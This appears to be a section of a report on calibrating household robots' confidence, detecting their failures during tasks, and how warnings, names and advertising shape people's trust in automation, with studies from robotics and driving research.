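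Ren and colleagues' guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, or more precisely that both are drawn independently from the same distribution, so calibrating on nine instructions about bowls provides no guarantee for laundry. The guarantee is also an average across tasks. If a fifth of a robot's tasks involved medicine, it could choose wrongly in every one of them and still meet an 80% target. The method checks only the choice of plan, so a robot that correctly chooses the plastic bowl may still drop it.

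Stricter targets require more calibration tasks. A 99% target requires at least 99, because with fewer the position (n + 1) × 0.99 is beyond the end of the list. A small calibration set may also be unusually easy by chance. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and made the cut-off stricter so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

A robot could meet any target by asking about everything, so how much help it needs also matters. In experiments, the method needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives. For plans with several steps, the method scores the whole plan by its least confident step, because one wrong step can make the plan fail.

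### Confidence before the first movement

A vision-language-action model chooses a movement, rather than one of a few sentences as a planner does. Some of these models, such as OpenVLA, break each movement into seven numbers that control the arm and gripper, and assign a probability to every possible value of each number. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven values the model picks and treat the result as its confidence in the whole task. Because this average measures confidence only in the next movement, they had to test whether it predicts success at the task.

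They did this for four models in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, with 500 attempts for each of 22 combinations of model and task set. These are four of the results, using the confidence before the first movement:

| Model and tasks | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, different objects | 88.0% | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, different goals | 75.8% | 0.151 |
| OpenVLA, ten mixed tasks | 53.2% | 0.381 |
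| UniVLA, different layouts | 97.2% | 0.162 |

If the error of 0.381 was all overconfidence, OpenVLA's confidence averaged about 91% on tasks it completed barely half the time. UniVLA's error must be mostly underconfidence, because its confidence can't be much higher than its 97% success rate. An owner who relied on that confidence would watch the robot needlessly. A high success rate therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration, though OpenVLA was better calibrated on the tasks it did well.

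Zollo and Zemel tried two repairs. In one, they gave the model the same task in 20 different wordings and averaged its confidence figures, while the robot still followed the original instruction. This cut OpenVLA's error on different objects from 0.060 to 0.036, but UniVLA's only from 0.162 to 0.157. Averaging removes noise caused by the choice of words, but it doesn't help much if the model is underconfident in every wording. It is also slow. Huang and colleagues measured 713 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 65 for their own method.

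The other repair is Platt scaling, which uses past attempts to fit a curve from stated confidence c to actual success:

corrected confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(αc + β))

Fitting sets α and β so that the corrected figures match the outcomes as closely as possible. Zollo and Zemel found that the seven parts of a movement can differ in calibration by a factor of two, so they fit a separate curve to each. In some cases this reduced the error by almost 20%.

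Newer models, such as π0.5, generate continuous movements and have no such probabilities to average. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how familiar the robot's situation is from the model's internal state, the numbers it computes before producing a movement. They assign a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment in a set of successful demonstrations and train a small network to predict the lists from the internal states. Because the lists are random, the network's best prediction for a situation is the average of all the lists assigned to it. Each number in that average has a square of 1 if the situation occurred once, but the square averages only 0.01 if it occurred 100 times, because the +1s and −1s nearly cancel. A large squared output therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation. Platt scaling, fitted on labelled successes and failures, then converts the output into a probability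 of failure.

With π0.5, the method had a Brier score of about 0.08 before the first movement and 0.07 during the task, compared with 0.09 for always announcing the average success rate. The improvement before the first movement is small, perhaps because the first camera image often shows little sign of what will go wrong.

Huang and colleagues also ran 151 attempts on a real robot arm. The expected calibration error was 0.05 for putting a toy duck in a cooker, 0.10 for putting a cup on a table and 0.16 for folding a towel, which succeeded in 24 of 48 attempts. These figures are hard to interpret because each task had only about 50 attempts. If testers sorted 50 attempts into ten groups of five, even a perfectly calibrated robot with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would show an average error of about 0.19. Zollo and Zemel tested only in simulation because a comparable study on real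 robots would take thousands of attempts.

### Alarms during the task

A robot can better estimate its chance of success once it starts moving. Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's confidence became much better calibrated up to about halfway through a task, then stopped improving or got worse. A robot that has already knocked a bottle over may still have high confidence in its next movement. In one simulated attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence fell sharply before the gripper touched the bottle and later knocked it down. A rule that stopped the robot whenever its confidence was low near an object would have prevented this, but in another attempt it would have interrupted a successful grasp.

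*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector trained specifically to raise alarms. A small network reads the model's internal state at each step and produces a failure score. It learns from past attempts labelled only as successes or failures, and it relies on the finding that failures in different tasks often produce similar internal states. The researchers compared it with simpler methods on several models in simulation:

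| Basis of the failure score | AUROC, tasks used in training | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen movement | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between successive plans | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Distance from stored successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Small network (*SAFE*) | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The top two rows average over fewer models because those methods don't work with all of them. In LIBERO, a successful attempt ends when the task is done, while a failed one runs to the time limit, so a detector could score perfectly just by measuring how long each attempt lasted. To prevent this, the researchers judged every attempt at a task at the point where the shortest one ended.

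If a robot grasps an object well and then drops it, labelling the whole attempt a failure trains the detector to treat the good grasp as a mistake too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector to locate the bad moment without labels marking it. The detector gives each moment a suspicion score. Training pushes the highest score in a failed attempt above the highest score in a successful one, and pushes scores within a failed attempt to be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. This improved accuracy by up to 11.7% over the best comparable detector. The method also outperformed a general vision-language model monitoring the robot, and ran over 2,000 times faster.

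The right signal for predicting failure depends on how the robot fails. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals that take little computation. One works well when an unfamiliar situation makes the robot move jerkily, and the other when the robot keeps retrying the same movement. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) also uses two signals, but one of them helps to avoid failures. The model proposes several movements, and the program picks the one it predicts is closest to what a human demonstrator would do. The program also pauses the robot if the model's internal state is too far from normal.

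All these detectors leave the robot's own model unchanged. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) instead retrains the model, OpenVLA, to be more confident during successful attempts than at a similar point in failed attempts at the same task. The model's original confidence had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, and retraining raised this to 0.74. The robot then completed an average of 55 of 100 test tasks, down from 58, though that drop could be chance. A simple detector reading the unchanged model reached 0.64, and the test was too small to establish that retraining was better. A separate detector is the safer choice for a maker whose robot already works.

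An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. Huang and colleagues tested this with 300 simulated attempts in which an expert controller could briefly take over. The robot succeeded 88.7% of the time without help, 94.7% when the controller helped in the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence, and 89.7% when it helped in a random 9%. The test somewhat favored the method, because the researchers chose which attempts to help after looking at confidence throughout each attempt. A robot at home would have to decide before it knew how the rest of the task would go.

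### Missed failures and false alarms

Every detector needs a threshold above which its score sets off the alarm. A low threshold catches more failures but interrupts more tasks that would have gone well. Conformal prediction can set the threshold using only successful attempts. The maker records the highest failure score in each of, say, 19 successes and sets the threshold at the eighteenth lowest of these scores. A new success then has at most a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, provided it resembles the others. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures, since an alarm that never sounded would also stay within the 10% limit.

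Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured both kinds of error. They had an AI model watch videos of robot attempts and mark when each mistake became apparent, then trained a detector on what came before that moment. A failure counts as caught only if the alarm sounds by then. The table gives average results for simulated tasks at different thresholds:

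| Target for false alarms | Familiar tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: failures caught in time | New tasks: false alarms | New tasks: failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| 30% | 29% | 83% | 57% | 77% |
| 50% | 46% | 92% | 79% | 90% |

Even on familiar tasks, the strictest setting misses nearly half the failures or catches them too late. Catching 92% of failures means interrupting almost half of successful attempts.

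An alarm is also less likely to be real when failures are rare, as with the detector for people in the robot's path. The robot in these tests failed 58% of the time, and at the 10% setting about 90% of alarms on familiar tasks were real. If a home robot failed in 5 of every 100 tasks and its detector performed equally well, the detector would catch 2.7 of the 5 failures and sound falsely in 8.8 of the 95 successes. Only about 23% of its alarms would then be real.

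The best threshold depends on how much a failure costs. The next table uses the same home robot and the detection rates for familiar tasks. It assumes that responding to an alarm or watching a task costs 50 cents, and that either prevents the damage if the owner is there in time.

| What a failure breaks | No alarm | Alarm at 10% setting | Alarm at 30% setting | Watch every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
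| Mug (€3) | €15 | €13 | €18 | €50 |
| Serving dish (€20) | €100 | €52 | €33 | €50 |
| Vase (€200) | €1,000 | €472 | €185 | €50 |

The alarm is barely worth using for mugs. It is most useful for the serving dish, where it saves the owner from watching everything. With the vase, she should stay in the room rather than rely on the alarm, because the failures it misses would be a greater loss than her time. A maker could let the robot adjust the alarm's threshold to what it is carrying.

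Podolinsky and colleagues also set targets for both errors at once. Their procedure tests many possible thresholds on calibration attempts and accepts one only if there is strong evidence that it meets both targets. If none passes, the procedure returns no threshold. With a limit of 20% on false alarms, the highest catch rate it could certify in at least half of the 14 test runs was 35%. With a limit of 10%, it could not certify any useful catch rate. These guarantees are much weaker than the average results in the table because they have to allow for chance variation in the calibration data. But when the procedure returns no threshold, the maker learns before selling the robot that the alarm isn't good enough.

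### Naming the kind of failure

An owner can respond better to "I may be holding the wrong object" than to an alarm that gives no reason. A robot about to miss its grasp can try again from another angle, but a better grip won't correct the mistake if it has chosen the wrong object. The detector from Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also predicts the type of failure, using ten categories such as a failed grasp, the wrong object, the wrong destination or no progress.

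For scoring, they merged rare categories, leaving seven in simulation and five on a real robot. At the first alarm, the detector identified the correct category 34% to 36% of the time on familiar simulated tasks and 20% to 26% on new ones, compared with 14% by chance. Its top three predictions included the correct category 56% to 60% of the time on new simulated tasks, compared with 43% by chance. On the real robot, it was right 54% of the time on familiar tasks but only 22% on new ones, compared with 20% by chance.

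On a new task, a robot with this detector could use the three most likely failure types to choose a cautious response, as Podolinsky and colleagues suggest, and stop completely if one of them is dangerous. It shouldn't announce a single diagnosis. They also showed individual examples of automatic corrections, such as pausing a robot that was about to miss a mushroom and moving its gripper towards the mushroom, but they didn't measure how often such corrections work.

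### What happens on unfamiliar tasks

The detectors work worst when a robot tries something new, which is when people most need a warning. Podolinsky and colleagues compared their detector with the one from *SAFE* by scoring how well each caught failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random as soon as the task began would score 20.

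| What was new | Podolinsky and colleagues: familiar | Podolinsky and colleagues: new | *SAFE*: familiar | *SAFE*: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task, but not the skill | 68 | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| The combination of familiar elements | 67 | 47 | 65 | 41 |
| The skill itself | 68 | 39 | 63 | 30 |
| The task, on a real robot | 48 | 26 | 45 | 25 |

On new tasks with a real robot, both detectors were only slightly better than the random alarm. The original tests of *SAFE* had a similar result on a real arm with 13 tasks, where no method reached an AUROC above 0.64 on tasks it hadn't trained on. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

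The guarantees also weaken on new tasks, which break the assumption behind them. In tests of *SAFE*, false alarms on new tasks exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. The double guarantee from Podolinsky and colleagues held in every certified run on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, depending on the target. Lyu and colleagues limit their guarantee to conditions like those in the calibration data.

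Recalibration can restore some of the accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested their method with changed objects, lighting and camera positions, after refitting the final probability curve on labelled attempts from each changed set of tasks. The ECE stayed between 0.02 and 0.04, but a robot in a new kitchen has no labelled attempts to refit with on its first day.

The period of supervision that each new kind of task needs can provide this calibration data. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector in about seven seconds on one graphics card and paid about one cent to label each failed attempt. Collecting enough failures is harder, because on a real robot each one may break something. Godwin recommends using recordings of supervised work and simulated failures checked against real ones. The maker should also recalibrate after any update to the robot's model, which may change the internal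 states that the detector was trained on.

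## Telling users what the robot cannot do

Manufacturers know about many of a robot's weaknesses long before a failure detector picks them up. They can describe these weaknesses in the manual, have the robot mention them when someone asks it to do a task, and have it signal trouble while it works. Researchers have tested all three kinds of warning, though often with software or simulated cars instead of household robots.

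### Before the first use

An experiment with software that assesses photographs of skin lesions suggests that explaining limits in advance has little effect on people's judgments. Ventura and colleagues divided participants into five groups and gave each a different introduction to the software. One group saw no examples. Three groups saw either two high-confidence assessments, two low-confidence assessments, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the assessment of the same lesion a lot.

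Whether the examples were confident or unsure made no difference. People who had learned about the altered photographs showed only small and inconsistent differences in their trust in individual assessments compared with people who saw no examples. No one's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person judged one of five sets of cases. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the software's actual performance, and the introduction for another 3%. But these figures exaggerate the contrast, because the software performed better on some sets than on others, and the gap between trust and performance would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating. In the trust ratings themselves, the set accounted for 6.4% of the variation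 and the introduction for another 5.4%, so neither had much influence.

People could learn from the last introduction that the software was fragile, but not which of the 15 assessments to doubt. A specific limit, such as "no thin glass", is easier to apply. Letting users watch the robot reach its limit safely might also help, for example by having it put plastic cups in a dark cupboard.

### When someone asks for a new task

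A manual cannot cover everything people will ask a general-purpose robot to do. Sheidlower and colleagues studied what people without robotics training want to know when they ask a robot to do a task it has never tried. They compared four kinds of information. The table illustrates each kind with a request to move a green bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, and the last column gives the share of people in their online study who agreed that it was useful.

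| Information | Example | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimate of its success rate | It expects to succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% |
| Robot's estimate of its most likely failure | It may pick up something other than the tea | 63% |
| Actual success rate on a similar task | It succeeded 4 times in 5 | 84% |
| Actual failure on a similar task | It grasped a can, then stopped before putting it in the refrigerator | 71% |

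For the online study, Sheidlower and colleagues recruited 112 people and excluded 11 who didn't finish or who repeatedly failed checks that they had read the information. The remaining 101 each judged 16 kitchen tasks from published tests of three robot programs, and saw every combination of the four kinds of information, from none to all four. For each task, they looked at a picture of the robot before it started, answered questions about it, and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers picked the video at random, with the chance of a success matching the robot's real success rate, which averaged about 66%.

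All four kinds of information made people feel better informed, both before and after the video. Success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures.

Feeling informed did little to make people comfortable with having the robot do the task in their home. The amount of information accounted for only about 1% of the variation in comfort, while the success rate accounted for 26%. People were more comfortable when the success rate was high, but descriptions of failures did not reassure them. That seems reasonable, since knowing that a robot may drop a can helps people decide where to stand but gives them no reason to feel more comfortable.

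People were also poor at predicting what the robot would do. Sheidlower and colleagues counted people as predicting success if they agreed that they were confident it would succeed. Only the robot's estimated success rate improved these predictions, and people were then right 61.9% of the time, compared with about 66% if they had predicted success for every task. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers counted "neutral" answers as predictions of failure. But even when people were most confident, the estimated success rate averaged about 76%, so they should have expected the robot to fail about one time in four.

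Preferences were almost evenly split, with 31 answers favouring past results and 30 favouring the robot's estimates. Past results are real, but they come from a different task, and 19 people said their usefulness depended on how similar the two tasks were. The estimates concern the requested task, but they can be wrong, and 11 people were sceptical of them. Another 20 used one kind of information to support another. Suppose a robot estimates a 95% chance of putting away a decanter safely, but it has succeeded with wine glasses in only 12 of 20 attempts. An owner who might leave the room after seeing only the estimate would have reason to doubt it and stay if they also saw the past results.

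The estimates in this study were more accurate than any real robot's would be, because Sheidlower and colleagues presented actual test results as the robot's estimates. A real estimate could be as badly calibrated as OpenVLA's confidence on the ten mixed tasks. Finding a similar task was also easier than it would be at home. Three lab members matched the tasks by the skills they required, which gave more consistent results than having software compare the descriptions. A home robot would have to find the match itself, and "put the can in the refrigerator" and "put the egg in the refrigerator" may be less alike than they sound.

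Some people used a cut-off for the robot's estimated success rate, and one found any estimate below 70% "iffy". A 70% chance of success might be enough for moving a can of soup, but the owner of a 200-euro vase should want at least 97.5% before leaving the room. A robot that gives a success rate could therefore also mention what would break if it failed.

Sheidlower and colleagues then asked 14 people in a university lobby for their views while a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in front of them. The arm usually succeeded, but it sometimes missed a can, pushed one into the shelf or dropped one. Most people again rated all four kinds of information useful, with no significant differences between them. Seeing the robot in person seems to have made them think more about consequences. One asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried about a can landing on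 a ceramic floor.

People in the online study also wanted to know how serious a failure would be and whether the robot could recover from it. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers report both the most common failure and the worst one. An owner may not mind that a robot usually fails by stopping halfway through a task, but she needs to know if it occasionally drops a pan of hot oil.

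### While the robot is working

Conditions can change during a task, and much of the research on warning people about this comes from driving simulators. In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed some drivers of an automated car a schematic uncertain face in unclear situations. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers who weren't shown the face. They were also more aware of the situation and understood better that the automation could fail. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) showed uncertainty as a row of seven bars. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, but took over faster when they had to.

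*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested an animated heartbeat on the dashboard of a simulated car. Thirty-four people rode on a motorway for 20 minutes while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Fog came and went, reducing visibility from about a kilometre to as little as 91 metres. Half of the participants saw the heartbeat, which rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car came upon a stopped vehicle and gave the driver seven seconds to take over.

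| | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time taken to react | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

Drivers with the heartbeat had a wider safety margin and swerved less sharply. The difference in reaction time was not statistically significant, so they probably did better because they already knew what was around them. Their trust also fell as the fog thickened, and they looked at the road more. Without the heartbeat, trust stayed much the same whatever the visibility.

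Everyone in the experiment could see the fog and had heard beforehand that automated cars can fail, but the drivers without the heartbeat had no sign that fog made this particular car less dependable. Similarly, the owner of a home robot can see a shiny worktop or a low sun but may not recognise that these cause problems for the robot.

Drivers who had the heartbeat also reported more effort and completed less of their tablet task, even in clear weather. Shortly before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display. The screen flashed red whenever the heart rate rose, but people still kept checking it and disliked having to. A robot's display would save its owner little attention if they had to keep looking at it, so a sound that plays only when something changes would probably suit a kitchen better. The same team's *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in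 Automated Driving* (2019) examines showing uncertainty separately for each driving function. A home robot could similarly show whether it is having trouble seeing or gripping, so its owner would know whether to turn on a light or dry the cup.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Unlike the heartbeat, which always matched the fog, a robot's stated confidence may not match its chance of success. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading confidence affects people's decisions. In the experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice. The advice came from a scripted program rather than a robot, and the program described its confidence as high, medium or low.

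The program was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles its confidence fitted its answer, being high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven its confidence was misleading because it was the reverse, and on the other five it was medium. The program's advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence fitted its answer, but by only 2 points when its confidence was misleading.

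Fregosi and colleagues report people's errors as ratios of odds, which convert roughly into these shares:

| What happened | Confidence fitted | Confidence misled |
|---|---|---|
| Person was right, advice was wrong, and the person gave up the right answer | About 1 in 8 | Nearly 1 in 3 |
| Person was wrong, advice was right, and the person still answered wrongly | Over 1 in 3 | More than 4 in 5 |

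In both rows, people followed confident advice more often than hesitant advice. Most of the waste came from good advice given with low confidence, which people nearly always ignored. So an underconfident robot, as UniVLA was in simulation, could lead its owner to do a lot of work herself needlessly.

The experiment probably doesn't give a precise measure of the effect. Everyone had the same puzzles in the same order with the same confidence labels, so the puzzles with misleading labels may have been harder. The program was also wrong half the time, and few people would keep a home robot that was wrong that often.

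### Showing inability through movement

A robot can also use its body to show that it is stuck. If it grips a cup that is too heavy and stands still, a bystander can't tell whether it is trying to lift the cup, waiting for permission or out of battery. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes a way for the robot to act out the attempt. Its hand stays on the cup while its elbow rises, as if straining to lift it.

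The program looks for the movement ξ, a sequence of arm positions, that minimises

c(ξ) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

while the hand stays where it got stuck and the arm avoids collisions. The second term keeps the movement smooth, and λ sets how much smoothness matters. The cost c is low when the elbow, shoulder and base move the way the hand would have moved if the robot had succeeded. Each of these parts contributes

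−‖v‖ ‖u‖ (cos θ)ᵏ

where v is the part's own movement, u is the movement the hand would have made, and θ is the angle between them. A higher k makes direction matter more compared with distance. Suppose the hand should have gone straight up. With k = 3, an elbow that rises 10 cm straight up contributes −10‖u‖, while one that moves 14 cm at a 45° angle contributes only about −5‖u‖. With k = 1, the two would score almost the same, and the robot might make a large but confusing gesture.

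Kwon and colleagues showed 120 people online videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup, opening a locked cabinet or pushing a shelf that wouldn't move. Half saw the robot act out its attempt three times, and half saw it repeat its failed approach three times. Of the people who saw the acted-out attempt, 95% ranked the robot's actual goal first out of four, compared with 60% of the others. The reason for the failure was harder to convey. People ranked the correct cause 1.98 out of five on average when they had seen the acted-out attempt and 3.02 when they hadn't, with 1 being the top rank.

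When people compared the two robots, they rated the one that acted out its attempts as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it. Neither robot completed its task, so the higher trust did not come from greater strength or skill. A robot is also easier to help when people understand its difficulty, since someone who sees it straining at a cabinet door can unlock the door.

The method covers only failures in which the hand cannot move the way it should. The robot needs words or a display to show that it has failed to see a glass or doesn't know how to grip it. The method also depends on the robot correctly identifying why it is stuck. If the problem is a software fault, acting as if the cup were too heavy would lead the owner to look for the wrong solution.

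### Whether admitting limits lowers trust

The driving studies offer some reassurance to companies that worry people will not buy or use a robot that keeps mentioning its weaknesses. Beller and colleagues found that drivers trusted the automation more and accepted it more readily when it had the uncertainty symbol. In the experiment by Kunze and colleagues, the heartbeat lowered drivers' trust in the car in thick fog, where less trust was warranted, without making them more uneasy.

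Whether a warning lowers trust in the right cases depends largely on how specific it is. Consider again the robot that gives advice on which garments can go in the dryer, with 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. Suppose the maker adds the message "This robot can make mistakes", and the user responds by rejecting a fifth of the advice they would have followed, at random. Alternatively, suppose 16 of the wrong recommendations and 4 of the right ones concern wool, and the maker tells the user to read the care label on anything woollen. If the labels are correct and the user treats everything else as before, the results are:

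| Warning | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 15 | 81 |
| "This robot can make mistakes" | 61 | 12 | 69 |
| "Read the care label on anything woollen" | 76 | 3 | 93 |

The general disclaimer reduces over-reliance, but it increases under-reliance by a larger amount. With the specific warning, the user reads 20 labels and ruins far fewer clothes.

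The random rejection in this example is an assumption, but experiments have found something similar. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) asked 400 people either to answer difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test or to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of full jars. People answered alone, then again with a language model's advice. One group also saw a standing reminder to verify the advice, another saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a third got advice that didn't state the answer outright.

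All three measures mostly made people rely less on the advice, whether good or bad. Only the reminder helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions, possibly because people can check an argument by rereading it but can't count jellybeans that are mostly hidden. If so, telling an owner to "supervise the robot" will help only if she can see what is going wrong in time to stop it.

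### When specific warnings help

Specific warnings have to point to the right cases. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a puzzle in which one partner describes a piece and an AI program, not a physical robot, picks it out and places it. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept each move or intervene, for example by undoing it or asking the program to check. The program had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

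| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's usual message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| A precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| The description, with doubts added to wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| The description, with doubts based on the program's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| The usual message and the puzzle board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

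The last column shows how often people made a good decision, either accepting a right move or refusing a wrong one, calculated from the acceptance rates and the program's 36% accuracy. With only the usual message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Describing the chosen piece helped a lot, because people could compare it with the one they had asked for. A home robot could likewise say "I have the tall glass vase" before it lifts anything.

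Expressing doubt about roughly half of the wrong moves helped almost as much as letting people see the board. But Poelitz and colleagues used the answer key to choose those moves, which no robot can do. When they used the program's own uncertainty instead, the benefit disappeared. Of the 42 moves the program flagged, 13 were right, and people accepted those only 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves came without a warning.

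Badly placed warnings would do even more harm if the robot were usually right. Suppose it made 90 right moves and 10 wrong ones, and people reacted to the warnings as they did in the study. Compared with descriptions alone, the program's own warnings would lead people to reject about 17 more right moves and catch less than one more wrong move. A robot with a weak failure detector should therefore describe its actions and warn users only in conditions the maker has tested.

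### Writing a warning people can use

Many warnings could be as vague as this one: "The robot may make mistakes. Supervise it at all times." To replace it, the maker needs to know when the robot fails. Suppose testers find that it drops 10 of 100 glasses when it puts them on the upper shelf with the kitchen light off, but only 1 of 100 with the light on. The warning can then cover four points:

| Part | Content |
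|---|---|
| Task | Putting glasses on the upper shelf |
| Condition | The kitchen light is off |
| Likely failure | The robot lets go too early and the glass falls (10 of 100 tests) |
| What to do | Turn on the light, or put the glass away yourself |

When someone asks the robot to put a glass away in the dark, it could say, "I dropped 10 of the 100 glasses I tried to put on this shelf with the light off. Please turn on the light." The manual should include the same information. If the light goes out during the task, the robot can stop and ask again.

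About 100 tests in each condition can distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 1% rate fairly reliably. But 1 failure in 100 tests is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, so this is too few tests to call the robot safe with the light on, and the owner of an expensive glass should still watch it.

Numbers also avoid some of the ambiguity of words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on a language model's answer depending on how it began. They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure" but 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident", though most people would struggle to explain how the two phrases differ. Nobody relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", so people would hardly ever use a robot that described a 10% risk this way. Percentages can be ambiguous too. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels instead because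 people disagree about whether 75% counts as high confidence. A count of past failures, with advice on what to do, leaves less to interpret.

The maker should also describe where it tested the robot, because a list of known weaknesses can't include the ones nobody has found. "Tested in 12 kitchens, none with glass shelves" tells an owner with glass shelves that the robot hasn't been tested with them. A warning that would appear on most days is no more useful than a general disclaimer. If a robot works mainly in the evening and fails in dim light, the maker would do better to add a lamp than a warning.

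## Names, appearance and advertising that promise too much

Most buyers come across a robot's name, looks and advertising before they read any warning. These suggest what the robot can do, whether or not anyone has measured it. Researchers have studied names mainly in cars with partial automation, which steer and control their speed while the driver supervises.

### How a name changes what drivers believe

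The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, telling them only the names. According to its *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names (Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). Each driver judged two names, so about 800 people judged each one, and a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

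These beliefs were close to the reverse of the truth. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, while Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers who let go of the wheel, using a camera instead to check that they were looking ahead. *What's in a name?*, an article on the same survey, adds that Autopilot had the highest share of "safe" answers for every behaviour, including texting and napping. Some drivers may have known Autopilot from the news, so the survey can't separate the effect of the name from that of the system's reputation.

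In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave a real system two invented names. They trained 90 people who had never driven a partially automated car, then had them drive for about 35 minutes in a Cadillac with its logos covered. Half were taught about "AutonoDrive" with materials that stressed its abilities and convenience, and half about "DriveAssist" with materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials gave the same basic safety information, and neither contained anything false.

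Nearly everyone in both groups understood that they had to keep paying attention. They differed much more in what they expected of the car, as these figures from AAA Carolinas' *New Research Shows Automaker Marketing May Lead to Overconfidence* show:

| Belief | "AutonoDrive" | "DriveAssist" |
|---|---|---|
| It would make me more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |
| It would make me more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |
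| It can slow down for a tight curve by itself | 56% | 27% |
| It can avoid a car alongside that steers into it | 42% | 4% |

Each group had 45 people, so the last row compares about 19 people with 2. All the training materials stated that the system could not avoid vehicles beside it.

The AutonoDrive group also spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. When the system switched off unexpectedly, they were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which funded the research. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour covers about 134 metres in that time.

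Driving the car did not correct most of these beliefs. Many of the differences in understanding between the two groups persisted, and some grew, even though 42% of the AutonoDrive group said after the drive that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Drivers learn little about what happens when another car swerves from half an hour of trouble-free motorway driving.

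The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the emphasis of the training changed with it. But a company that calls a product AutonoDrive is unlikely to emphasize its weaknesses in advertising, so buyers would normally experience the combined effect.

Overselling may also eventually reduce users' trust in a maker. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier simulator experiment in which 51 people read about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. One group read an accurate description, another read one that left out possible problems, and a third read one that included problems that didn't exist. The group that wasn't told about possible problems started with high trust, but lost it over three drives and finished with less than either of the other groups. In a later study on real roads, 15 drivers tended to forget limits they had learned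 about in training but never encountered. Users may similarly forget that a robot can't handle thin glass if it has never had to.

### The California case against Tesla

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences over its advertising of driver-assistance features. According to the allegations set out in the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's marketing from May 2021 used the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published this, and the DMV said in December 2025 that they still couldn't.

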